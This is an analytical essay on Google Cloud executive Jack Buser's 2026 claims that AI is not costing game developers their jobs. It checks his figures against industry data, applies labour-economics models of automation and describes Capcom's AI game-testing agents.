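# Google Cloud's claim that AI is not taking game-development jobs

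## What Google Cloud's games chief said, and the industry he said it to

Jack Buser manages dealings with video-game companies at Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents out computing power and sells AI models to other businesses. On 24 August 2026 he spoke at Gamescom Dev, the developers' conference held alongside the Gamescom trade fair in Cologne. He addressed a common fear that game companies adopt generative AI so that they can do without the people who make the games. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code, sound or 3D models in response to instructions.

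Buser said he had yet to find a game company saying "we're going to put AI into practice to get rid of this team", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Google says survival sim Colony, from blockchain studio Parallel, is the AI …* (2026), which appeared the next day. "That just doesn't happen. I just haven't seen it," he said, but he then conceded that "it must happen out there somewhere".

Those remarks don't quite agree with each other. "That just doesn't happen" is a claim about the whole industry, and Buser takes it back with his concession. He is left saying only that he hasn't met a company that adopts AI with the declared purpose of removing a team. A studio could bring in AI to save time and discover a year later that it needs fewer artists. It could also avoid hiring by leaving posts empty as people quit, without laying anyone off. Buser could be reporting his experience honestly in either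 case, but there would still be less work for people who make games.

In the summary line that search engines and link previews use, Mobilegamer.biz described Buser as countering the claim about jobs and "citing Capcom, Plarium, Nexon and Square Enix as examples". The body of the article doesn't connect the four companies to that claim. The reporter, Neil Long, lists them in a separate paragraph as partners that use Google's AI: Capcom for debugging, Plarium for crunching data, Nexon for moderating players' chat, and Square Enix for non-player characters (NPCs), which software controls. Buser may have offered them as proof that jobs are safe, but the body of the article shows only that he named four customers and how they use the AI.

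### Buser and what Google Cloud sells

Buser has spent about thirty years selling new technology to the games industry. According to Gizmodo's *Meet the Google Exec Trying to Convince a Skeptical Gaming Industry*, he started out promoting Dolby's sound technology for consoles such as the PlayStation 2. At PlayStation he worked on PlayStation Home, an early virtual world, and on the subscription service PlayStation Plus. Google then hired him for Stadia, which ran games on Google's own servers and streamed the picture to the player. He was global director of business development for games there, according to PC Gamer's *Google executive responsible for AI has a solution for the game industry's …*. Google decided in 2022 to close Stadia and shut it down in early 2023. By the time DFC Intelligence interviewed him in 2023, he was director of game industry solutions at Google Cloud.

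The older part of that business provides online games with the servers that players connect to, the databases that record what they own, and the analytics that track what they do. Buser told Gizmodo that this area is largely solved and that talks with studios now centre on AI. Google Cloud offers studios its Gemini models and Vertex AI, a platform for building AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. It pitches these tools to nearly every department, for generating artwork and code, automating testing, producing marketing material and running characters that hold a conversation. Its sales material repeats Buser's message on staffing, promising to automate routine work, "freeing up valuable human resources" for complex and creative tasks.

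In *What players don’t realise is that their favourite games right now were …*, a Mobilegamer.biz interview from earlier in 2026, Buser said that all ten of the largest game companies by revenue are Google Cloud customers "to some degree". So he sees a great deal of the industry, but as someone who sells to it.

### How studios make games, and who does the work

A game starts in pre-production, when a small group of designers, writers and artists settles its ideas, look and plan while programmers build rough prototypes. The team grows in full production. Artists and animators make the characters, places and objects; programmers write the code that moves them; designers lay out the levels and tune the difficulty; writers supply the story and dialogue. Throughout, quality assurance (QA) testers repeatedly play unfinished versions to look for faults, and write up each one so that a programmer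 can reproduce and fix it. Developers call the whole sequence the development pipeline. Buser told Gizmodo that it now takes five, seven or even ten years for a great many games.

Developers' work on a game used to end at release. Buser (2025), in *Ready player infinity*, describes the old trade as a packaged-goods business in which the developer's relationship with the customer ended at the sale. From around the 2010s, games became services that run continuously, and live operations became a job of its own. Staff watch what players do, work out what they like and make new content to suit them, a cycle that can take weeks or months. A successful online game therefore provides work for analysts, artists, programmers, moderators and support staff for years after launch.

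Much of the cost of making a game is people's time. TechSpot puts the cost of one employee in an expensive city such as Los Angeles at $15,000 to $20,000 a month, including benefits and overheads. At those rates, a team of 200 costs $36 million to $48 million a year. To make games much cheaper, a tool has to save a lot of paid hours, and Buser hopes studios will use those hours to make more games.

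Many of the people who do this work are not on the studio's payroll. In *The State of Video Gaming in 2026*, the analyst Matthew Ball (2026) puts outside suppliers' share of all spending on game content at a record 35.5% in 2025, up from 30.6% in 2017. He finds that the recent growth came mainly in core creative work such as art, design and programming, rather than in testing and translation. His examples include a hit from the studio Team Cherry that credits 3 people inside the company and 94 outside it. At Pocketpair, the maker of *Palworld*, the figures were 97 inside and 93 outside.

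This matters to what Buser said because a company's headcount usually leaves out contractors and suppliers, so a publisher could halve the artwork it buys from them without getting rid of any of its own teams.

### Record sales and tens of thousands of layoffs

Ball estimates that players spent a record of about $195.6 billion on PC, console and mobile games in 2025, up 5.3% from 2024. Companies still laid off about 9,200 people that year, bringing Ball's total for 2022 through 2025 to nearly 44,000. Layoffs were 40% lower than in 2024, but private funding for game makers fell by another 55% and publishers kept cancelling projects.

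The tally counts reported layoffs but not hiring, so it can't show how far employment fell. Some hiring did return, and trackers counted more than 13,000 open jobs at the end of 2025, though these were increasingly in cheaper places than where the layoffs had happened.

Ball argues that the industry shed so many jobs despite record sales because the growth went to other companies. Chinese publishers captured about half of the growth in player spending since 2019. Outside China, Roblox, a platform on which users build games for one another, accounts for 60% of the growth since 2021. The number of new PC games each year has risen by 150% since 2019, and games compete for people's time with short videos, online betting and other pastimes, among which he also counts AI chatbots. Bain's *Squeezed in the Middle* (2025) describes a similar bind for the largest studios, which face rising costs and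 slower timelines as well as pressure from fast-growing small developers.

Buser can fairly point out that game companies had many reasons unrelated to AI to cut staff. The layoff total alone is therefore poor evidence that AI took the jobs. It is also no evidence that AI didn't, since a company short of money has good reason to want software that saves labour.

### Where Buser's figures come from

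In interviews, Buser supports his case for AI with three figures: the cost of making games, the hours players spend on old games, and the industry's profits. He has cited a source only for the hours.

He told Mobilegamer.biz that the cost of development "across the entire industry, mobile included" had nearly doubled since 2017. Capacity's *Why telcos can’t afford to ignore what’s happening in gaming right now* (2026) puts the rise at roughly 90%. The nearest independent check is from the consultancy BCG (2024), which found that budgets for AAA games (the industry's most expensive productions) on PC and console grew 6% a year from 2017 to 2022, and projected growth of 8% a year from then until 2028. Compounded, these rates give a rise of about 69% by 2025 and 82% by 2026, so "nearly doubled" is a generous rounding for big-budget games. BCG's estimate leaves out mobile. Costs within individual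 series have risen far more steeply over longer periods. Werner's *Game budgets are growing at insane rate* cites *Final Fantasy XIII*, which cost just over $50 million in 2009, and *Final Fantasy XVI*, which cost about $220 million fourteen years later.

Buser's wording to Mobilegamer.biz could refer to either cost per game or total spending. Ball estimates that total spending on game content grew by $11 billion (39%) between 2019 and 2022, but by only $2.3 billion (6%) between 2022 and 2025, which is less than inflation. Total spending matters more for jobs because it includes developers' pay. If each big game costs more and total spending barely grows, companies can pay for fewer of them, which fits the cancellations.

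The playtime figure is the easiest to trace. Buser credits it to the market-research firm Newzoo, whose *The PC & Console Gaming Report 2024* (2024) puts games at least six years old at 61% of hours played in 2023. But Newzoo's *PC & Console Gaming Report 2026* (2026) gives 53% for that same year, and 54% for 2025. The two editions seem to count a game's age differently. Both show the share of old games jumping by at least twelve points in a single year, but that year is 2022 in the first edition and 2023 in the second. Newzoo attributed the 2022 jump to one game, *Fortnite*, entering the oldest age bracket.

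Buser was right when he told Mobilegamer.biz "more than half", but not when he told Gizmodo "the vast majority of playtime globally". Newzoo's hours cover only PC, PlayStation and Xbox in 37 countries, and exclude mobile games, China and India.

Buser concludes from these two numbers that companies spend twice as much to compete for less than half of the playtime. New games got only 13% of playtime in 2025, and Ball, who leaves out the yearly sports and shooter sequels, puts their share at 4 to 7%. But the market open to a new release is a good deal larger than Buser's arithmetic suggests, because new games get a larger share of spending than of playtime. In Newzoo's revenue data for the United States and five European countries, 2025's new releases account for about 32% of spending on PC, 39% on Xbox and 44% on PlayStation. People pay for a new game up front, whereas they play *Fortnite*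 for years without paying much.

His third number is that operating profits have fallen by an average of about 7% a year since 2021, to below their pre-pandemic level. Over four years, that compounds to a drop of about a quarter. He gave Capacity no source, but the number probably comes from Ball's work. Buser's figure of nearly $200 billion for global spending matches Ball's total, and his remark to Mobilegamer.biz that growth is going to Roblox and Chinese companies closely follows Ball's argument. Ball finds that the combined operating profits of 33 publishers have declined since 2019, even as players' spending rose by more than 40%.

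Those 33 exclude Chinese companies and publishers owned by platform companies such as Sony or Microsoft. If they are Buser's source, "the industry" in his sentence means independent publishers outside China, such as Capcom, Nexon and Square Enix. A combined total can fall while some companies do very well, so it can't show whether any one of them was under pressure to cut staff.

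## How much the executive's own testimony can show

Buser had spent most of 2026 reassuring interviewers about AI's effect on game developers before he spoke at Gamescom Dev. His wording changed from one interview to the next, and some versions of his claim are much easier to defend than others.

### From the Iron Man suit to "a single example"

In January he compared AI to the powered armour in the *Iron Man* films. According to eWeek's *Google Cloud's Gaming Chief Thinks AI Is the Iron Man Suit* (2026), he told Business Insider that "It's still you inside the suit of armor", but you can now do things you couldn't do before. He urged the technology chiefs of game companies to make AI available to their staff. TechSpot, which made fun of the comparison, quotes him advising companies to win staff over by explaining what the technology can do and "what your intentions for the technology are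 and what they are not".

In *This is not a sustainable business model*, an April interview for the trade site GamesIndustry.biz (Forbes-Calvin, 2026), Buser said that the industry had lost so many jobs "because the business of video games is broken". He said that anyone in a studio who feared for their job was feeling a pressure "outside of anything to do with AI". Later that month he told Capacity that Capcom, which uses Google's AI to test its games, had "still got all the people".

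In late August, Buser said at Gamescom Dev that he hadn't found a company that adopts AI to get rid of a team, though he supposed there must be one. In an interview Gizmodo published a week later, the reporter asked how developers could keep the same number of people and also pay Google for its models. Buser replied, this time without allowing for any exceptions, that he couldn't think of "a single example of where a team size has gotten smaller". He said studios had "just bolted on" the AI to their existing teams.

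He has consistently compared AI to an Iron Man suit. In a Google Cloud blog post that August, he called it an exoskeleton that "does nothing without the intent of the human pilot inside". Plunkett (2026), in *Is This All You Can Conjure*, replied that Iron Man suits don't exist. The comparison does address the fear that a studio will have nobody in it, but it doesn't show how many people a studio needs. If one programmer using AI can do what three did before, the studio can keep all three and make a bigger game, or make the same game with one.

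The comparison is a poor fit for AI agents, which work by themselves, yet Buser (2026) promotes agents to studios in *A new era of gaming* as a way to automate tedious development work. He seems aware of the problem, since he told Gizmodo that the comparison might fail "depending on how deep you go into the Marvel universe". As Palumbo points out in *Google Cloud's Jack Buser*, the suit has its own AI in the films.

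### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Buser has made separate claims about companies' motives, the size of their teams and the cause of the industry's layoffs. Evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

At Gamescom Dev he made a claim about motive, that companies don't adopt AI in order to get rid of a team. A single case, such as an email in which managers justify buying an AI tool by the jobs it will remove, would refute the claim that no company ever does, but he has already given up that claim in his concession. To refute the weaker claim that such companies are rare, a critic would need many cases, which are hard to find. Managers keep this reasoning in private documents, and their motives are usually mixed. A manager who wants to ship a game faster and spend less on it may not know how much the prospect of a smaller team influenced the decision.

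The executive told Gizmodo that he can't think of any team that has shrunk after adopting AI. This is a claim about results, so staff lists from before and after would settle it, whatever anyone intended. A studio that buys AI to shrink a team may find that the tool isn't good enough and keep everyone.

One team that shrank because AI was doing some of its work would refute this claim. The cause matters because teams also shrink when a publisher cancels a project. Buser's claim can still be true of a studio that leaves posts unfilled or buys less from outside artists.

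In April, Buser attributed the layoffs of the past few years to rising costs and falling profits. One studio that replaced its testers with AI wouldn't refute that, since he is explaining tens of thousands of dismissals. A critic would have to show that a large share of them would not have happened without AI. That looks very hard for the cuts of 2022 and 2023, when most of these tools were new or didn't exist yet. Even Plunkett, a games journalist who is very hostile to AI, blames the industry's biggest problems on "the ineptitude and shortsightedness of everyone's managers and owners". But Buser's explanation covers past layoffs, so even if it is right about 2023, it may not hold for 2027.

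Outsiders can best check Buser's claim about causes, because there are public records of costs, sales and profits. His claims about motive and team size rest on his own experience. When he says he hasn't seen something happen, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely he would have been to see it if it had.

### What Buser is in a position to see

He visits many customers in Japan, the rest of Asia and the West, and he told Capacity that Google has "a front-row seat". If studios were routinely buying AI and openly replacing people with it, he would probably know, so his testimony is decent evidence that this isn't happening.

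Buser may not know much about his customers' staffing. The ten largest game companies are Google Cloud customers "to some degree", and his examples in Mobilegamer.biz's *What players don't realise* were Plarium and King, the maker of *Candy Crush Saga*. Both use Google Cloud for things like bringing scattered data together. A supplier can do that for years without learning how many level designers the customer employs. Buser gave no count of his customers' staff to Gizmodo, GamesIndustry.biz or Capacity.

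The timing of Buser's claim also affects how much he could have seen. He told Gizmodo that his people go into a studio, break down its development pipeline and look for points of friction. The studio decides later how many people its next game needs, and it has no obligation to tell its software supplier. Many of Buser's customers are still near the start of this process. In January he predicted that in 2026 developers would go from using AI in one or two parts of their workflow to using it throughout. In April he told Capacity that the work studios were doing at the time "won't come to market for another year or two". If he is right, August 2026 was too early for him to have seen much of an effect on team sizes, whatever the effect turns out to be.

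Suppose, as an invented example, that five of his customers have cut a team because of AI. If he had an even chance of learning about each one, he would hear of none only 3% of the time, so "I haven't seen it" would be strong evidence that there weren't five. If his chance was one in ten, he would hear of none 59% of the time, and the remark would be very weak evidence. This calculation assumes the five cases are independent, but whatever kept him from hearing about one would probably keep him from hearing about the rest, which weakens the evidence further.

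There is a hint that Buser is fairly unlikely to hear about jobs lost to AI, or that he doesn't count every case he could. In July 2025, Mobilegamer.biz's *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools* quoted anonymous employees who said King was cutting people whose work would pass to AI tools they had helped to build. They didn't say the tools were Google's, and neither King nor its owner, Microsoft, had commented when the article appeared. Still, Buser names King as a major customer, and the same site interviewed him eight months later, though he may have read the allegation and not believed it.

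Buser also sells the product. Gizmodo introduced him as the man "in charge of selling the shovels" in a gold rush, and his March article for Google Cloud has an offer of $300 in free credits next to his name. A seller of AI benefits when people believe it takes no jobs, because frightened staff resist it. Buser told Business Insider that adopting AI has as much to do with a company's culture as with getting the tools running, so reassuring staff is part of selling it.

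Even if the executive is honest, he could easily have too favorable a picture of AI's effect on jobs. The customers whose results he knows best are probably the ones that agreed to appear in Google's publicity, and a company that is replacing a team with AI is unlikely to volunteer for that.

Buser also has a pitch for the people who hold the budgets, who want to hear that AI saves money. In the same March interview with Mobilegamer.biz, he praised tools that produce marketing images "without endless art reviews and countless people sitting there". Those people may now have fewer meetings and more time for other work, but he didn't say what happened to them.

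His most believable remarks are the ones that don't help him sell anything. At Gamescom Dev he conceded that AI "must" have replaced a team somewhere, and he admitted to Gizmodo that predictions had often failed in his thirty years in the industry. PC Gamer's *Google executive responsible for AI has a solution* criticizes him over Stadia, which it describes as an overhyped promise that went nowhere. That is a fair reason to discount his forecasts about cheaper games and new genres, but it has much less bearing on whether he is accurately reporting what he has seen at his customers' studios.

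### If studios hide their use of AI

Buser's explanation for why surveys of AI use differ makes his testimony harder to rely on. In Google Cloud's own survey, which GamesBeat covered in *90% of games devs are using AI in workflows*, roughly nine in ten developers said they use AI, while Buser puts the figure in other surveys at 40 to 50%. He told Mobilegamer.biz that the gap comes from developers' "willingness to tell you".

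If Buser is right that about half of the developers who use AI won't admit it to a pollster, then a studio that plans to replace its artists with AI is very unlikely to admit that, because the admission would be far more damaging. Buser has never heard a company say it has such a plan, but he should give that less weight the more concealment he believes there is.

The executive could reply that studios keep quiet about AI in front of players, who have turned on several games over AI-generated art, but have no reason to hide their use of it from the company that sells it to them. In private, they may be frank with Google about the savings they want. So the two positions don't contradict each other.

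The reply has limits, though. Buser addresses his advice to technology chiefs and development teams, and a finance director planning cuts may well be keeping the plan from both. A customer that did tell Google about its plan would also expect Google to keep it confidential.

Survey results also differ because the respondents and questions differ. If Buser accepted that explanation instead of his theory, he would lose his reason for treating nine in ten as the true figure.

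Concealment weakens the executive's claim about motive most. A company can hide its reasons more easily than it can hide that a team has shrunk, because laid-off employees talk to reporters, as King's employees did.

### What he meant by "right size"

In the April interview, Buser made the remark that has caused him the most trouble: "If anything, AI is going to help us right size these business models." Andy Chalk of PC Gamer thought it revealed that Buser's goal is to protect profits, not people. Chalk called "right size" a euphemism for laying off even more people and quoted the Cambridge dictionary, which defines it as making a company a more effective size, "especially by reducing the number of people working for it".

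Chalk is right about what the word usually means, and Buser was careless to use it when talking about people who are worried about their jobs. But the dictionary definition describes what a manager does to a company, and Buser was talking about business models. He had also just said that the pressure on studios has nothing to do with AI. "If anything" then introduces a contrast, that AI isn't the threat and may even help, so an admission that layoffs are coming would make no sense at that point. PC Gamer printed both sentences. Palumbo reprinted long extracts from the interview but left out the sentence about pressure, which removes the contrast.

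Earlier in the interview, Buser had also explained that he thinks game budgets and development times are the wrong size. He would like games that now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to cost tens of millions and take only a few years to make.

A game can get that much cheaper without anyone leaving if the team finishes it sooner. A team of 200 in an expensive city costs $36 million to $48 million a year, so five years of work costs $180 million to $240 million, and two years costs $72 million to $96 million. Buser told Capacity that AI could cut development to two or three years, so he can, without contradicting himself, promise much cheaper games and say that no team has shrunk.

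Buser's words therefore suggest that he wants games made faster and more cheaply, and Chalk overreaches by treating "right size" as a slip that reveals planned layoffs. Chalk's underlying worry is harder to dismiss. Buser can fairly say that the pressure on studios comes from outside AI, but he is also urging them to respond to it with AI. A publisher with falling profits might buy AI tools and then find it can manage with fewer testers. AI would then have made those job cuts possible, even though the pressure came from the market.

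Even the team of 200 is safe only while it has a game to make. If it finishes in two years instead of five, that game provides 60% less paid work, and the studio needs another project to keep everyone on. Buser expects there to be one, and told Gizmodo he hopes publishers will get three or four "shots on goal" where they now get one, as they did in the PlayStation 2 era. That depends on what publishers do with the money they save, which Google doesn't control.

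## How a labour-saving tool can cut, keep or add jobs

A publisher that saves money on labour for one game can spend it on another game or keep it. Economists usually analyse that choice by treating a job as a set of tasks and asking whether a person or a tool does each one.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the first result of automation the displacement effect, in which a machine takes over tasks that people used to do. A game tester, for instance, walks a character into every wall of a level to look for gaps, writes up the faults, and judges whether the fights are too hard. If an AI agent takes over checking the walls, the same game needs fewer hours from testers.

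Automation can also create work. Testing now costs less, so the studio may be able to afford a larger level or a second game, which would need designers, writers and animators. Economists call this the productivity effect. The agent also creates new tasks, such as setting it up and deciding which of its thousands of reports describe a real fault. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that such tasks always raise the demand for labour, provided people have the advantage over machines in doing them.

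In their model, automation by itself may or may not reduce the number of jobs, but it always reduces workers' share of income. A studio could keep every employee and still pay them a smaller share of its revenue, because some of that revenue now goes to Google.

The worst tool for workers may be one that saves only a little money. If an agent costs nearly as much as the testers it replaces, the testers lose the work and the studio saves too little to pay for anything new.

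### How much more a studio has to make

The labour a studio needs equals the number of games it makes times the labour in each game. If AI saves a share *s* of the labour per game, the studio can keep everyone busy only if its output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). For a studio of 100 people, that works out as follows:

| Labour saved per game | Staff needed for the same output | Staff needed for double the output | Output needed to employ all 100 |
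|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 180 | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 70 | 140 | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 10 times |

As a tool saves more labour, the output needed to keep everyone employed rises slowly at first and then very fast. A studio might well absorb a 10% saving by adding a few levels. But an AI seller's promise that nobody will lose work becomes harder to believe as the saving it advertises grows.

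"Output" here has to include the size of a game. A studio that spends its saved hours on a bigger map is producing more, even if it still releases only one game.

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) applies the same equation to whole industries and adds prices. If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, the number of jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of ε, employment is multiplied by (1 − *s*) to the power (1 − ε). If a 30% saving in labour lowers prices by 30%, 100 jobs become about 120 at an elasticity of 1.5 and about 84 at an elasticity of 0.5.

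The American cotton industry first added jobs and later lost them. During the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the work required more than tripled. Bessen argues that people eventually had most of the cloth they wanted, so further price cuts did little to increase sales. Mills making broadwoven fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition explains some of that fall.

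It isn't clear which of those stages games are in. Total playtime on PC, PlayStation and Xbox was flat in 2025, according to Newzoo, which suggests that people already have about as much as they want. But price still deters some players. In a BCG survey of about 3,000 players (2025), 49% said they wait for discounts and 31% said they would skip purchases if prices rose. Newzoo also finds that games under $50 are driving the growth in sales of paid games. None of these figures measures how much demand changes with price, and studios may not pass lower production costs on to players.

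When a game has marketing costs, sales must respond more strongly to a price cut to preserve jobs. Gizmodo's interviewer told Buser that marketing sometimes costs twice as much as making the game. For such a game, a 30% saving on development lowers the total cost by only 10%. If the price then falls by 10%, sales must rise by 43% to keep all the developers employed, which requires a price elasticity of about 3.4.

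### Five games instead of one

In March Buser told Mobilegamer.biz that players would no longer wait seven years for a single game, because "that studio can make five games" in that time, and that it would be fine if only two of them were hits.

AI has to save 80% of the labour in each game for the same staff to make five games in seven years. The three or four "shots on goal" he mentioned to Gizmodo would require saving 67% to 75%. Mobilegamer.biz reported that at Gamescom Dev he credited the studio Series Entertainment with cutting its development time by about 90%.

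The best part of Buser's argument is about risk. Two hits in five games suggests that each game has a 40% chance of success. A studio that makes one game has a 60% chance of having no hit, but a studio that makes five has only an 8% chance, if each game's success is independent of the others. Buser told Gizmodo that a single bad game can now put a team in deep trouble. If he is right, spreading the risk across several games would save some jobs even if AI never created any.

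But the 40% has to hold for games that each get a fifth of the human labour. PCGamesN's *Google Cloud Games boss claims AI lets devs make more games* raises the concern that studios will treat the tiny details players enjoy finding as low-value work and drop them.

The 40% also has to hold when every other studio does the same. Something like this is already happening on Steam, the largest store for PC games, which requires developers to disclose AI-generated content. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* (2026) reports 18,409 new games on Steam in 2024 and 29,554 in the first eleven months of 2026. Games with an AI disclosure rose from 2,215 to 12,311, which accounts for about 90% of the total increase. Some of those games would have come out anyway, and developers may have become more willing to disclose, but AI probably played a significant part in the increase.

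Few of the new games find an audience. WN Hub reports that 720 games came out on Steam in one week of late summer 2026, and 530 of them had drawn fewer than ten reviews. For *Three years of AI on Steam*, Sulka Haro, who runs the studio Mainframe Industries, recorded all 53,597 games released there between July 2023 and July 2026 and estimated their revenue from the number of reviews. His main finding is that the top 1% of games take about 94% of the money, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*. *Steam上萬款作品數據* (楊, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the study, puts the median at about $300 among games with any reviews.

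Games with an AI disclosure reach 100 reviews, or about 3,000 sales, only 55% as often as other games do, according to a study reported by the Chinese site 3DM in *Steam游戏使用AI新调查* (2026). GamesRadar+ was too favourable to games using AI when it concluded from the same study that they are just as likely to fail as the rest.

Some developers in Haro's data have also done roughly what Buser describes. 3DM's *研究称2028年Steam至少一半游戏都会使用AI* (2026) reports that AI users are about three times as common among developers who released five or more games. Haro blames these prolific developers for much of the flood of low-quality games. Yet 89% of the publishers with an AI-disclosed game have released just one. Three years is too short to judge a large studio by the number of games it releases, since even at Buser's pace it would have finished only two.

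This evidence applies more to hobbyists than to Buser's customers. Many games on Steam come from individuals and tiny teams with no money for advertising. Their failures suggest that players already have enough games to choose from, but a fifth game from Capcom might still sell. Some games with AI disclosures sell very well. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites an estimate of $660 million for their combined gross. GamesRadar+ lists *Arc Raiders*, *Crimson Desert* and *NBA 2K27* among the games with a disclosure, though all three come from sizeable studios and none is a quick, cheap experiment.

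Some of Newzoo's figures are encouraging for Buser, even though old games take more than half of playtime. In the United States and five European countries, new releases other than yearly sequels rose from 16% of spending on PC games in 2022 to 30% in 2025. Playtime outside the 20 most popular PC games grew by 44% over the same period. So there is more room for new games than in 2022, but probably not for five times as many, since 79 games still account for 80% of PC playtime.

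Each of the five games also needs its own marketing. A game might cost $100 million to develop and $200 million to market. Five games at $20 million each would cost the same $100 million to develop, but five campaigns of the old size would cost $1 billion. Buser also wants AI to speed up marketing departments, and it can make the pictures for a campaign, but a studio still has to buy the advertising space.

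### Why an unchanged team doesn't cost less

If every studio kept its staff and made more games, but players spent the same in total, the industry could still pay everyone, because its income and payroll would not change, ignoring marketing costs. The usual objection that players won't buy five times as many games is therefore weaker than it looks. But the industry would be slightly less profitable than it is now, because it would also have to pay for the AI.

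Buser says studios keep their teams and also get "much closer to a sustainable business model". For the industry as a whole, both can happen only if players spend more or some cost other than staff falls. Spending will probably grow somewhat. Newzoo forecasts a 17% rise for PC and console games between 2025 and 2028, not adjusted for inflation.

A hypothetical studio employs 100 people at a total cost of $20 million a year and takes five years to make a game, so the game costs $100 million. The game earns $90 million, and the studio loses $10 million. The studio then buys AI for $1 million a year, which saves 30% of the labour.

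If the studio keeps everyone, it finishes in three and a half years and the game costs $73.5 million. That is about a quarter less per game, although the studio's yearly costs have risen from $20 million to $21 million. If the game still earns $90 million, the profit is $16.5 million, or $4.7 million a year. If the studio instead cuts its staff to 70 and takes the usual five years, the game costs $75 million and the profit is $15 million, or $3 million a year.

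Keeping the team makes the studio more money unless each of the more frequent games earns less than $84 million, 7% below what the old ones earned. The example leaves out severance pay and the loss of experienced people, both of which favour keeping the team. Even so, two managers with the same tool could make opposite decisions because they expect different sales. The cautious one has a reason to cut staff, since that plan doesn't depend on selling more games.

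The price of the AI matters too. Gizmodo asked Buser whether the models change development time, cost or sales enough to justify what publishers pay for them, a question that came from Luke Dicken, the former head of AI at the publisher Take-Two. Gizmodo thought it might take years to find out, since games take so long to make.

### Losing jobs without a layoff

A manager who wants to cut a studio's staff from 100 to 70 may not have to dismiss anyone. If 10% of employees leave each year and the studio replaces none of them, the staff falls to 90 after one year, 81 after two and about 73 after three. The studio has no layoffs to announce, but the people it would otherwise have hired lose out without knowing it.

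A studio can avoid hiring even while its headcount grows. One that planned to expand from 100 people to 130 but stops at 110 because of AI has avoided creating twenty jobs, though an outsider would see only the ten it added. Companies may also shift their hiring away from the jobs most exposed to AI, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out. A studio that replaces two departing concept artists with two engineers has the same headcount but less work for artists.

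People on temporary contracts are even easier to cut, because the studio only has to let their contracts run out. Outside suppliers have even less protection. Matthew Ball estimates that suppliers receive 35.5% of spending on game content. At that ratio, a studio with 100 employees also buys the work of about 55 outsiders, if they cost the same per person. A 30% saving across all 155 equals the work of about 46 people. The studio could make the whole saving by spending less on suppliers, without shrinking its own team.

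### What only measurement can settle

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes in its account of the task model that the net effect on jobs can't be worked out from how productive the machine is. The saving in labour is also easy to overstate. A tool that halves the time for tasks making up 40% of the work on a game saves 20% of the labour, not 50%, and less if someone has to correct the results. With a 20% saving, the studio needs 1.25 times its old output to keep all its staff, rather than double. To learn how demand responds, researchers would have to follow what studios release and earn for years after they adopt AI.

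It is also uncertain who will get the new tasks. Buser told Mobilegamer.biz that Capcom uses Google's AI to generate thousands of ideas for things like pebbles and blades of grass. Sorting through them could be new work for a junior artist, but Buser says Gemini does that too and passes the most promising ideas to the art director. He says the art team can then concentrate on the main characters and big enemies. That work is more interesting, but each game has a limited amount of it.

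History does not guarantee that enough new tasks will appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before their study partly to faster displacement of workers and slower creation of new tasks for people.

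## Capcom's testing agents and its growing staff

Buser's main example for his argument that AI leaves teams intact is Capcom, the Osaka company behind *Resident Evil*, *Street Fighter* and *Monster Hunter*. He told Gizmodo that Capcom's development team is "the exact same size" as before it adopted AI agents to test its games. Outsiders can check much of this example because Capcom's engineers have publicly explained how the agents work and the company publishes its staff numbers every year.

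### How the agents test a game

Three Capcom engineers gave the fullest account of the company's testing agents in July 2026 at CEDEC, a Japanese developers' conference. Inven Global's *Capcom's Quest for Efficient AI-Driven Testing* (2026) covers their talk step by step. The engineers built their system for *Monster Hunter Stories 3*, a role-playing game released in March 2026.

Automated testing is older than generative AI, but the older tools rely on information that programmers leave in unfinished versions of a game, such as the character's exact coordinates. Capcom removes this information from the version it sells, so people had to test that version by hand. The engineers wanted a program that could play it as a customer does, from start to finish, using only the screen image and a simulated controller.

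The playing agent first identifies what is on the screen by extracting any text, looking for known icons and checking for particular colours. If a scene is hard to define by rules, such as a title screen, the agent sends the picture to a vision-language model, an AI model that accepts both images and text. It then selects the next button using rules written by the engineers. To travel between towns, for instance, the agent opens the menu, looks for the destination prompt, finds the cursor by its teal colour, checks the name of the place, confirms, and waits for the screen to go black. To cross open ground, it compares the view or the mini-map with pictures of the same route from a development version of the game.

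Fights are too varied for fixed rules alone, so language models choose the moves, using a database of each monster's weaknesses. Engineers can also describe a style of play in ordinary words. If they ask for a fight without healing, the program removes the healing potion from the list of options so the model can't pick it by mistake. When the character gets stuck, the agent tries to travel elsewhere, then reloads a saved game, and finally marks that part as impossible to finish and skips it.

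Google Cloud's *How Capcom Is Leading the Way for Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026) describes other agents that inspect the game's visuals, using Gemini to tell technical faults from deliberate choices, such as the atmosphere of a horror game. Predictive agents use past faults to estimate where the game will break next, and send more automated players there. In the engineers' version, a language model goes through the last month's fault reports, tags them by monster and location, ranks them, and sets up new tests for the worst areas. When the game crashes, the system compares the crash with earlier ones and files a report only if the crash is new.

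The next step, checking the reports against the game director's concept, comes closest to human judgement. Shinichi Inoue, the Capcom vice-president in charge of AI, told the Japanese site 4Gamer that another agent does this largely while people are asleep and passes on the problems that probably conflict with the concept. He said people no longer have to do "enormous amounts of manual verification work", as translated in Automaton's *Capcom engineers say even the smartest AI "can't match our creators"*.

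At nine each morning, the system summarizes the night's results, and people decide what to do about them. "Humans must always guarantee quality," said Kazuki Abe, a technical director at Capcom, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Capcom* (2026). He said people control the AI's instructions and results, while the AI handles the steps in between.

When Gizmodo asked whether this leaves room for QA testers, Buser said "Absolutely". His example was a tester who has read the design document and notices that a sword is more powerful than it should be. But Inoue's agent already does part of that job by comparing what happens in the game with what the director intended. Testers may still judge whether a fight is fun, but Buser's division of labour is less secure than he suggests.

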